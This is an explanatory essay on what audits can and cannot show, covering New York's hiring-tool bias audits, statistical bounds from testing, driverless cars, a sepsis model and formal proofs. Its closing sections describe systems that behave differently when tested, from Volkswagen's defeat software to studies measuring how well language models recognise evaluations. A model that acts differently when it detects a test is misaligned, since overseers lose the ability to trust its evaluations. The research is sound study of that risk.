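Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

An employer can usually find out how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report this. But that number alone doesn't determine the ratio. If the tool selected 20 of the 50, the ratio would be exactly 0.8 if all 50 were women, but 0.53 if the 20 selected were men and the 30 rejected were women. The auditor also needs the applicants' demographic details, which many prefer not to give.

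### What 116 audits reported

The city keeps no public collection of the audits, so Gerchick and five colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them. They found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions, but they probably missed some.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure may make discrimination look more common than it is, because an audit can report 20 or more ratios once it has combined sex with race. In the smaller sample studied for *Null Compliance*, 96 per cent of ratios were above 0.8. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4 per cent chance of being low, about 56 per cent of audits would contain a low one, so the two results are compatible. Some low ratios will also come from small groups, in which a few decisions can change the rate a lot. None of the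 low ratios came from comparing men with women alone.

Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the others. Where an audit gave the number of unknown applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible range for each ratio. If all the unknown applicants could belong to whichever group was being examined, 70 per cent of the ratios might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants divided between groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent. In the worked example, 25 of the 50 unknown applicants are women under the second assumption, and the lowest possible ratio rises from 0.53 to 0.64.

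Neither percentage estimates how many tools have an adverse impact. They show how often the published figures are too incomplete to rule it out.

The data that auditors did have often reflected the employer's own hiring poorly. The law allows auditors to pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool, and from different kinds of job. An airline's audit might therefore be based largely on data about a bank's applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted results for tools from the vendor HireVue that probably came from the same analyses. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

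Auditors may also use test data when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. They did so in sixteen per cent of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with `random.uniform`, a Python function that picks any number in a range with equal probability. Scores drawn this way for every group will be roughly equal across groups, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

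Even with better data, the scoring rate can miss a disparity because it counts only how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an automated test, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 of whom are men. At that cut-off, the impact ratio for women is 0.25. An auditor who follows the formula correctly would still report no difference between the sexes.

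### Breaches and lawful omissions

Some of these problems are breaches of the law, but Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset to non-compliance.

| Finding | Is it a breach? | What the reader cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers could not find the date the employer first used the tool in 86 per cent of audits | Yes, if the employer disclosed it nowhere | How long the tool has been in use |
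| 54 per cent of audits contain an impact ratio above 1 | It departs from the law's formula, which compares each group with the highest | How the group compares with the most selected one |
| The researchers could not identify the job in 62 per cent of audits | No | Whether the tool treats applicants for that job fairly |
| The data comes partly from other employers | No | What happens to this employer's applicants |
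| Sex or race is unknown for some applicants | No, if the audit gives their number | How the unknown applicants would change the ratios |
| The audit leaves out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data | No | How that group fares, even if it has nearly 2,000 members in a sample of 100,000 |
| The scoring rate uses the median | No, the law requires it | What happens at the employer's real cut-off |

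Stricter enforcement would address only the first two rows. The other rows account for more of the difference between the published ratio and what job applicants experience.

Vendors and auditors sometimes made claims that the figures could not support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" various standards, in some cases even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

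### How an average can hide the harm

Pooling data from different jobs can do more than make the result less clear. Suppose a tool screens applicants for warehouse and finance jobs, and 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each.

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 | 45 | 1 |
| Finance | 30 | 45 | 0.67 |
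| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1 |

The pooled ratio shows perfect equality even though both jobs have a problem. The finance tool has an adverse impact on Black applicants, and white applicants have a ratio of 0.75 in the warehouse.

The example is based on an explanation that the economist Sarah Bana gave to Dunham (2026) in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Bana and her colleagues had found roughly this pattern in real data. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor pymetrics had screened all of them. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model trained on the employer's existing staff recommended or rejected them.

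Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below 0.8, and an earlier study by pymetrics's own researchers had reached the same result. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, since discrimination is assessed job by job under American guidelines. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6 per cent) met both conditions. Some positions will meet them by chance when hundreds are tested, and correcting for this lowered the share to 10.6 per cent. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against them.

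These figures date from before Local Law 144 took effect, so they are not the result of a failed audit under it. They also have the same gap as the city's audits, since about 60 per cent of applicants did not report their race. But both methods were applied to the same applications and the same tool, differing only in the level of aggregation, and Local Law 144 permits the method that found nothing.

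Even an audit of every position would examine only the tool, not the rest of the hiring process. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined the whole process at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and then draw up shortlists by hand. Men and women had nearly the same outcomes overall. For mid-salary jobs, however, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 of men's, just under the four-fifths threshold. The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. An impact ratio cannot reveal this absence, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate, and Local Law 144 does not cover age in any case.

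Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a firm that carries out such audits. The analysis had no data on candidates' skills or experience, and differences between the candidates might explain part of the gaps. But an auditor who examined only the platform could not have seen what the agency's staff did with the search results.

### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked for audits on the websites of 391 employers and found 18. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool falls within the legal definition. That definition depends partly on how much weight managers give to the tool's score, so two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit.

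The study calls a case "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The employer might have no such tool, or might believe the law does not cover the one it has. It might also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and decided that publishing it was riskier than a fine. If many employers did that, the published ratios would look better than the full set, so the 96 per cent above 0.8 is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

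The department responsible for enforcement was poorly prepared to investigate. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. She also reported few complaints and described the department's approach as "education-first" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

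### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Its findings offer one explanation for why there were so few complaints. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. In one case the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer.

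The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

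The difference between 1 and 17 is large, but the 17 are potential violations that nobody has fully investigated. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. The department also took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so even a perfect review could not have found an employer that had published nothing.

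According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. It cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Because the department had mostly waited for complaints and received few, its lack of evidence is weak evidence that most employers were complying.

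The department has changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

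It is less clear how much of this has reached Local Law 144. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt still wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) that compliance could tighten quickly "if" the department carried out the recommendations. More staff may catch more missing or defective audits, but they will not change the use of the median in the scoring rate or stop auditors from pooling jobs, since the rules allow both.

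### Is a narrow audit better than none?

Supporters of the law can reasonably reply that before 2023 the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups, and now it has some. *Null Compliance* criticises the law but accepts that the law increased public information and created a place to experiment with auditing methods. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise 116 audits only because employers had to publish them. A fixed formula also limits an auditor's freedom to try several measures of fairness and report the most flattering one, which is a danger when the client is paying.

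The point about public data seems right, but the data is hard to find and easy to lose. Employers often posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive, which would fix this cheaply.

The law fixes the division at the end of the calculation but leaves auditors a good deal of choice over the data that goes into it. An auditor who wanted a good result could get one through these choices, without changing the formula. Auditors can use historical data from one employer or several, and choose the period it covers. If there is too little historical data, they can create test data with very few constraints.

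One improvement would be to keep the formula but require employers to publish more of the underlying numbers. For each position and each cut-off in use, they would report how many people in each group applied and how many the tool selected, with the same figures for applicants of unknown sex or race. Anyone could then calculate both the pooled and the separate ratios, which would further reduce the auditor's discretion. The main statistical difficulty is that many positions have few applicants, so their ratios would be unreliable and the figures might identify individuals. Bommasani and colleagues set a minimum of 30 applicants who had reported their race, and a law could set a similar minimum.

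Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's Local Law 144. It requires employers to notify people about the tools but, unlike the New York law, does not require bias audits. Cunningham and Witt note that Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. Employers will therefore have a reason to test but no common formula, so a worker may not be able to compare two employers.

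More revealing figures would also carry more legal risk for the employers that publish them. A ratio of 0.67 for a named finance job is much more useful to a claimant's lawyer than a pooled ratio of 1, and *Null Compliance* points out that no federal body has offered protection to employers that publish their audits. Some employers would probably then decide that the law did not cover their tool. A better measure would therefore need a regulator that looks for employers with no published audit, which the department declined to do in 2025.

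## What tested cases show about untested ones

Even with a well-chosen measure, an audit describes only the cases tested, and the people who rely on it usually care about other cases. The hospital already knows which of the auditor's 3,000 letters were urgent and wants to know whether the tool will catch next week's urgent letters. Under certain conditions, an auditor can calculate how strongly the test supports the conclusion that it will.

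### The rule of three

Suppose the tool misses each urgent letter with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it misses none of n letters is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a test without misses is unlikely. An auditor can therefore rule out the values of p that would have made the result very unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5 per cent. The largest value that remains is the solution of

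(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, when a test finds no misses, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases tested. For 3,000 letters, that is about 1 in 1,000, which is the limit in the tool's specification. A smaller test could not have supported that limit at 95 per cent confidence, even with no misses. With one miss, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so the auditor would have needed about 4,700 letters.

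The 95 per cent describes the test method. If the true miss rate were above 1 in 1,000, fewer than 5 per cent of such tests would produce no misses. The probability that the rate is below that limit also depends on how good such tools usually are, so it may not be 95 per cent.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The auditor drew the letters at random from the kind of urgent letters the tool will receive.
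- The results are independent. Suppose the letters came from 100 practices, 30 from each, and the tool can either read a practice's template or not. The test then contains only 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3 in 100.
- The tool does not change, and it behaves in use as it did in the test.
- The doctors who labelled the letters recognised the urgent ones. If they overlooked the subtle cases, those letters never entered the test.
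- The auditor reports every test. In ten such tests, a tool with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one perfect result.

### Letters that were not in the test

Now suppose that 10 per cent of the hospital's real urgent letters are handwritten scans. The test contained none, and the tool misses 20 per cent of them. Even if it never misses a typed letter, the overall miss rate is

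0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

or 2 per cent, which is 20 times the limit. At the upper bound for typed letters, the overall rate is 2.09 per cent. The hospital receives about 10,400 urgent letters a year, so the tool would miss at least 208 of them, all handwritten. The auditor's bound of 1 in 1,000 is still correct for typed letters.

Testing more typed letters would not help. If the auditor ran three million without a miss, the bound for typed letters would fall to 1 in a million, but the overall miss rate would stay at 2 per cent. Testing 14 randomly chosen handwritten letters would give the auditor a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss.

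Nobody would know the 20 per cent figure before testing. An auditor who knew only that a tenth of the letters were handwritten could conclude that the overall miss rate was between 0 and about 10.1 per cent. Nearly all of that range comes from the untested letters.

Random sampling from everything the hospital receives would have brought in about 300 handwritten letters, but it does not reliably find rare types. If a type makes up 1 in 10,000 urgent letters, the chance that 3,000 random draws contain no example is

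0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

so about three such tests in four would include none. The auditor would need roughly 30,000 letters for a 95 per cent chance of including even one, and one letter is not much evidence about how the tool handles the type. Rare types are better found by looking for them, for instance by asking doctors which unusual letters worry them.

### How much testing a very low failure rate needs

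Engineers encountered these limits long before current AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as flight controls, which may be required to have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

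One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to below 0.001 after six fixes. According to the fitted curve, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of two letter tools misses 1 letter in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same letter only once in a million. But some letters are hard for any tool. If 1 letter in 1,000 is so badly written that both tools miss it, using two gives no improvement. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together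 far more often than independence would predict. Even a 100-year test would probably not reveal that two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, although that rate might be a thousand times higher than independence would imply.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. With one input a day in use and ten a second in testing, the testing time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. The letter tool is closer to this case than to a flight control system. But someone has to decide whether each answer is right, and the hospital may run out of real letters. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 urgent letters without a miss, about 29 years' worth at this hospital. The supplier could generate artificial letters, but someone would have to show that they resemble real ones.

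Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an observer believed beforehand. For an observer with almost no prior belief, the chance that a system runs for a further time t, after running without failure for a time t₀, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore give even odds on another 1,000 without one. Someone who wants even odds on a million failure-free hours after the same test must have believed in something close to a million before the test began.

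Regulators have sometimes responded by limiting how much reliability anyone may claim. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 demands without a failure could support that figure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but notes that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

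### Driverless cars, before and after release

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the formula behind the rule of three to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car did no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before their release, at least for deaths and injuries.

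Driverless cars have driven many more miles since, but mostly with paying passengers. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 270 million autonomous miles by September 2026. This is close to the 275 million miles, although that figure assumes no deaths and uses a national average that includes motorways. Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers runs to March 2026 and covers 220.6 million miles, which Waymo considers too few to report a statistically significant result for fatal crashes alone.

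The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 94 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. In three of its five areas it had no crashes of the serious kind, which allows a direct use of the rule of three:

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes | Human rate per million miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate |
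|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

Waymo's figures show a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in all three areas. The upper bound on Waymo's rate is well below the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Austin and Atlanta, so zero crashes in those two cities do not show, at this level of confidence, that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than people do. Drivers with the average human rate would have about a 7 per cent chance of covering the Austin distance without a serious crash. Anyone who expects Waymo to be safer than human drivers in Austin is relying partly on its record in other cities.

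An independent study suggests some caution about predicting untested cases from tested ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. But Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than the human rate. A prediction for Austin based only on the other three cities would have been wrong.

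The early Austin result may have been due to chance, a problem that Waymo has since fixed, or something specific to minor crashes. Austin was the newest of the four markets, so its figure is probably based on few miles, and the study counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's later data for Austin shows 79 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark.

Waymo's own comparison is also limited to ordinary streets in cities that don't get much snow. It leaves out motorways, where Waymo had driven few miles. It combines all the software versions Waymo has used, because dividing the miles between them would weaken the statistics. Waymo relies on a separate safety review before releasing a new version, and the record on the road supports trust in that review more than trust in any one version.

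### A sepsis model in a different hospital

The best-known case of a medical AI system that did worse outside its development conditions is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a company whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

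The Michigan team measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. At the score the hospital used for alerts, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It also flagged 6,971 stays, only 12 per cent of which involved sepsis. In 183 cases, it flagged sepsis that doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, and these are the cases where such a model could help most.

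Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The study also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the gap may come partly from the change in definition and partly from the change in hospital. Either way, the model's published accuracy did not carry over to what doctors in Michigan needed from it.

According to the health news site STAT, Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The company changed the definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Local training is a sensible way to address the problem because the model is then developed partly on data from the hospital's own patients. The 2021 figures apply only to the original version, so the revised one needs its own tests.

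Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, re-evaluated the original model and found that it did about as well as chance once they excluded scores calculated after doctors had begun to act. The model had probably been picking up the doctors' own suspicions from the tests and drugs they ordered. Its accuracy could therefore differ at a hospital whose doctors order those tests later, or for other reasons, even if the patients were the same.

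### When the conclusion is a proof

The difficulty may come only from sampling, in which case a proof that the software works would remove it. In formal verification, a person or an AI model states a property in a precise mathematical language and writes a proof that the code has it. A small program, the proof checker, checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again.

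Formal software verification used to be extremely laborious. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before a proof could succeed.

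One result establishes that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. Single-threaded programs do one thing at a time. Testing could not establish this, because there are far too many inputs to try. In the earlier form, "version V meets requirement R for every case in domain D under assumptions A", the words "for every case" are literally true of this result.

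The proof shows nothing about cases outside D, such as a larger input, a program that runs several tasks at once, or a program that returns the wrong answer without a memory error. Suppose the letter tool's supplier proved that the code for opening files never crashes on a letter of up to 20 pages. The hospital would be certain of that but would know nothing more about whether the tool recognises sepsis. Nobody has a mathematical definition of an urgent letter, so the supplier could not state the property that matters most to patients precisely enough to prove it.

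In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini described two weaknesses of proofs. The first was that proofs could contain errors, which they expected better techniques to reduce, and machine checking has largely done so. The second, which they considered more fundamental, was that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and the description may not match the real thing. They thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problems at the time. Proofs now seem to give that assurance for the properties in Anthropic's project, though the formal description may still not match reality.

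Mathematics also shows how to extend a result soundly beyond its original domain. If someone proved that whenever the library is safe for inputs of one size it is also safe for the next size up, that proof would link the cases already covered to the rest, and the result would extend to inputs of every size. For letters, hospitals and cities, something other than a mathematical proof has to link the tested cases to the untested ones.

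### Why evidence needs a link

Imagine two letter tools that give identical answers on all 3,000 typed letters. One reads handwriting well, and the other never flags a handwritten letter. The auditor's record would be the same for both, so it cannot show which one the hospital has bought. The general argument is short:

1. Evidence favours one possibility over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second.
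2. Unless something connects the tool's performance on typed letters with its performance on handwritten ones, the typed results are equally likely whether it reads handwriting well or badly.
3. The typed results therefore support no conclusion about handwritten letters until someone adds an assumption that connects the two.

The philosopher David Hume made much the same point in the eighteenth century about using the past to predict the future. The point also applies inside an audit's domain, because the auditor has not tested most typed letters either. But there the auditor can link the tested letters to the untested ones by drawing the test letters at random from the typed letters the hospital receives. The rule of three depends on this random sampling, so it works only inside the domain.

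Newer statistical methods can relax the conditions, but they still need a link between tested and untested cases. Vadlamani and colleagues discuss Conformal Fairness, a method for auditing a system when its cases are no longer independent draws from one unchanging source. Such methods still require exchangeability, which means roughly that every order of the cases is equally likely. If the hospital's letters change after the audit, the order matters and exchangeability no longer holds.

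People judging untested cases usually have more than test results to go on. An engineer knows how the tool works, an experienced doctor knows which letters resemble each other, and a tool that has succeeded on many different kinds of letter will probably work on one more. This is consistent with the argument, because such knowledge is what links the tested cases to the untested ones. A conclusion about the untested cases can be only as secure as that knowledge.

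Littlewood and Strigini describe a way to put a number on this. If A is the linking assumption, then

P(failure) ≤ P(failure if A holds) + P(A does not hold)

The formula is cautious because it treats the system as certain to fail whenever the assumption is false. Suppose an auditor is 95 per cent confident that the tool treats handwritten letters like typed ones, for which the miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The cautious figure for a handwritten letter is then about 51 in 1,000, of which 50 come from doubt about the assumption. Testing more typed letters could lower the figure by only about 1 in 1,000, so the auditor would do better to test the assumption.

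### Knowledge of how the system works

Suppose the tool converts every letter into plain text before rating its urgency. If the converter reads a handwritten letter perfectly, the rest of the tool receives the same text as it would from a typed letter with the same words. This is a good reason to expect the results for typed letters to hold for handwritten ones, provided that the converter reads handwriting well and doctors write much the same things by hand as they type.

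An auditor can check both conditions. To find the converter's error rate, the auditor compares the converted text of some handwritten letters with the originals. The auditor then puts the same kinds of error into typed letters and counts how many more of them the tool misses. The auditor can use these results to predict the miss rate for handwritten letters, write the prediction down, and test it on a fresh sample. If the prediction is badly wrong, the auditor has misunderstood the mechanism.

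Inferring from tested cases to untested ones works less well when nobody understands the system in detail. An engineer can build a bridge to carry twice the expected load and reasonably trust it under any lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such measure of stress, and that its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events. A large neural network is at least as hard to reason about. People can also easily be mistaken about what a model has learned. In the Michigan studies, a model that seemed to predict sepsis was probably responding in part to what doctors were doing.

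### Similarity and past success

A hospital may trust a tool because it worked at ten similar hospitals. If each hospital is an independent trial with the same chance of success, and the observer starts with no view of that chance, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of success at the next one as

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of successes so far without a failure. After ten, it is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. That may be good enough to start a trial, but not to stop watching the tool. The calculation also assumes that the new hospital belongs with the other ten, and for software Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity that could settle this.

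An auditor can at least test a proposed measure of similarity on past results. The supplier might claim that hospitals are similar if they have the same mix of specialties and the same record system. The auditor could predict each of the ten hospitals' miss rates from the hospitals most like it, then compare the prediction with the real rate. If predictions from similar hospitals are no more accurate than predictions from the others, the supplier has chosen the wrong features. With only ten hospitals the check is rough, and it cannot reveal a feature that all ten share and the eleventh lacks.

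### Varied tests

Success on many types of letter is better evidence about a new type than success on one. An auditor who reasons this way has to count types rather than individual letters. Suppose the 3,000 letters fall into 20 types, with 150 of each, and the tool handles every type well. For a conclusion about untested types, the test contains 20 trials. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of types that the tool handles badly is about 14 per cent, and even this assumes that the 20 types are a random selection from those that will turn up.

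The tested types are rarely representative of the untested ones, because people tend to test the types they have already thought of, which are also the types the supplier has prepared for. A fairer check is to have the supplier develop the tool without seeing any letters of several types. The auditor then compares the tool's miss rate on those types with its rate on the familiar ones. A large gap would mean that the earlier success came mostly from preparation. If the gap is small, the auditor has some reason to expect the tool to cope with the next unfamiliar type, as long as someone other than the supplier chose which types to withhold.

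## Systems that behave differently when tested

An auditor who tests the tool on letters drawn at random from the hospital's inbox can apply the results to the other letters only if the tool treats a letter the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The auditor also assumes that each recorded measure keeps the same meaning. For example, if the hospital judges the tool by how often staff overrule it, a fall in that rate is good news only if staff still check as carefully as before. The rate could also fall because they have stopped checking.

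A tool can behave differently in a test without anyone intending it to. If the supplier runs an accurate model at quiet times and a faster, cruder one when letters pile up, an auditor who tests on a quiet Sunday measures only the accurate model. Testing at busy times would reveal the difference. A system that responds to signs of the test itself is much harder to audit.

### Volkswagen's diesel software

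American regulators used to test new diesel cars mainly in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds, and instruments measured the exhaust. Volkswagen's cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

Researchers at West Virginia University then fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They published the results in 2014. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that passed on the rollers, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone could not explain the excess.

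In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected the official test from the steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The laboratory results were accurate. The instruments worked, the cars tested were the same as those customers bought, and their emissions on the rollers were within the limit. American law banned software of this kind, but repeating the official test would never have exposed it because the cars would have passed every time.

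### Measuring evaluation awareness

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training, perhaps because test questions tend to be tidier than real requests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to say, that it is being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed the models 746 records of conversations and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked closed questions about which kind each record was. They scored the answers by the area under the curve, the measure used in the sepsis study, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each company scored highest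 among that company's models.

Li and colleagues build on an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), which used 1,000 records from 61 sources. The best score on that benchmark was 0.83 overall, but 0.95 on tasks in which a model acts as an agent, the role in which it can do the most damage.

Such scores are sensitive to details of the method. All the models judged records produced by Claude models to be more like real use, regardless of who was being imitated or tested. Which model produced a record explained about 11 per cent of the variation in their judgements. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The test records also contained many short questions and answers, while the records of agents in real use were mostly coding sessions, so a model could score well partly by recognising the type of task.

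Other researchers count how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document published with the model, where Anthropic reports that this rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. A low rate is hard to interpret because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six openly available models wrote with their internal activity. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, to find a direction in each model's internal activity that separated the two. They then checked whether it also separated real conversations from test questions. It did so with an area under the curve above 0.7 in the best layer of each model, but at least 93.9 per cent of each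 model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness. An auditor who took the lack of such signs as proof that a model had not recognised the test could easily be wrong.

The internal signal is also not entirely clear. Some layers did worse than chance, and the signal hardly predicted which individual answers would mention a test. Real conversations differ from test questions in many ways, so the signal may partly reflect style or subject.

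### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it would in real use. Let q be the share of test cases that the system recognises, a its failure rate in those cases and b its failure rate in the others. Then

failure rate in the test = q × a + (1 − q) × b

If the system never mistakes real use for a test, and the cases are otherwise alike, its failure rate in real use is b. The test therefore understates the failure rate by

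q × (b − a)

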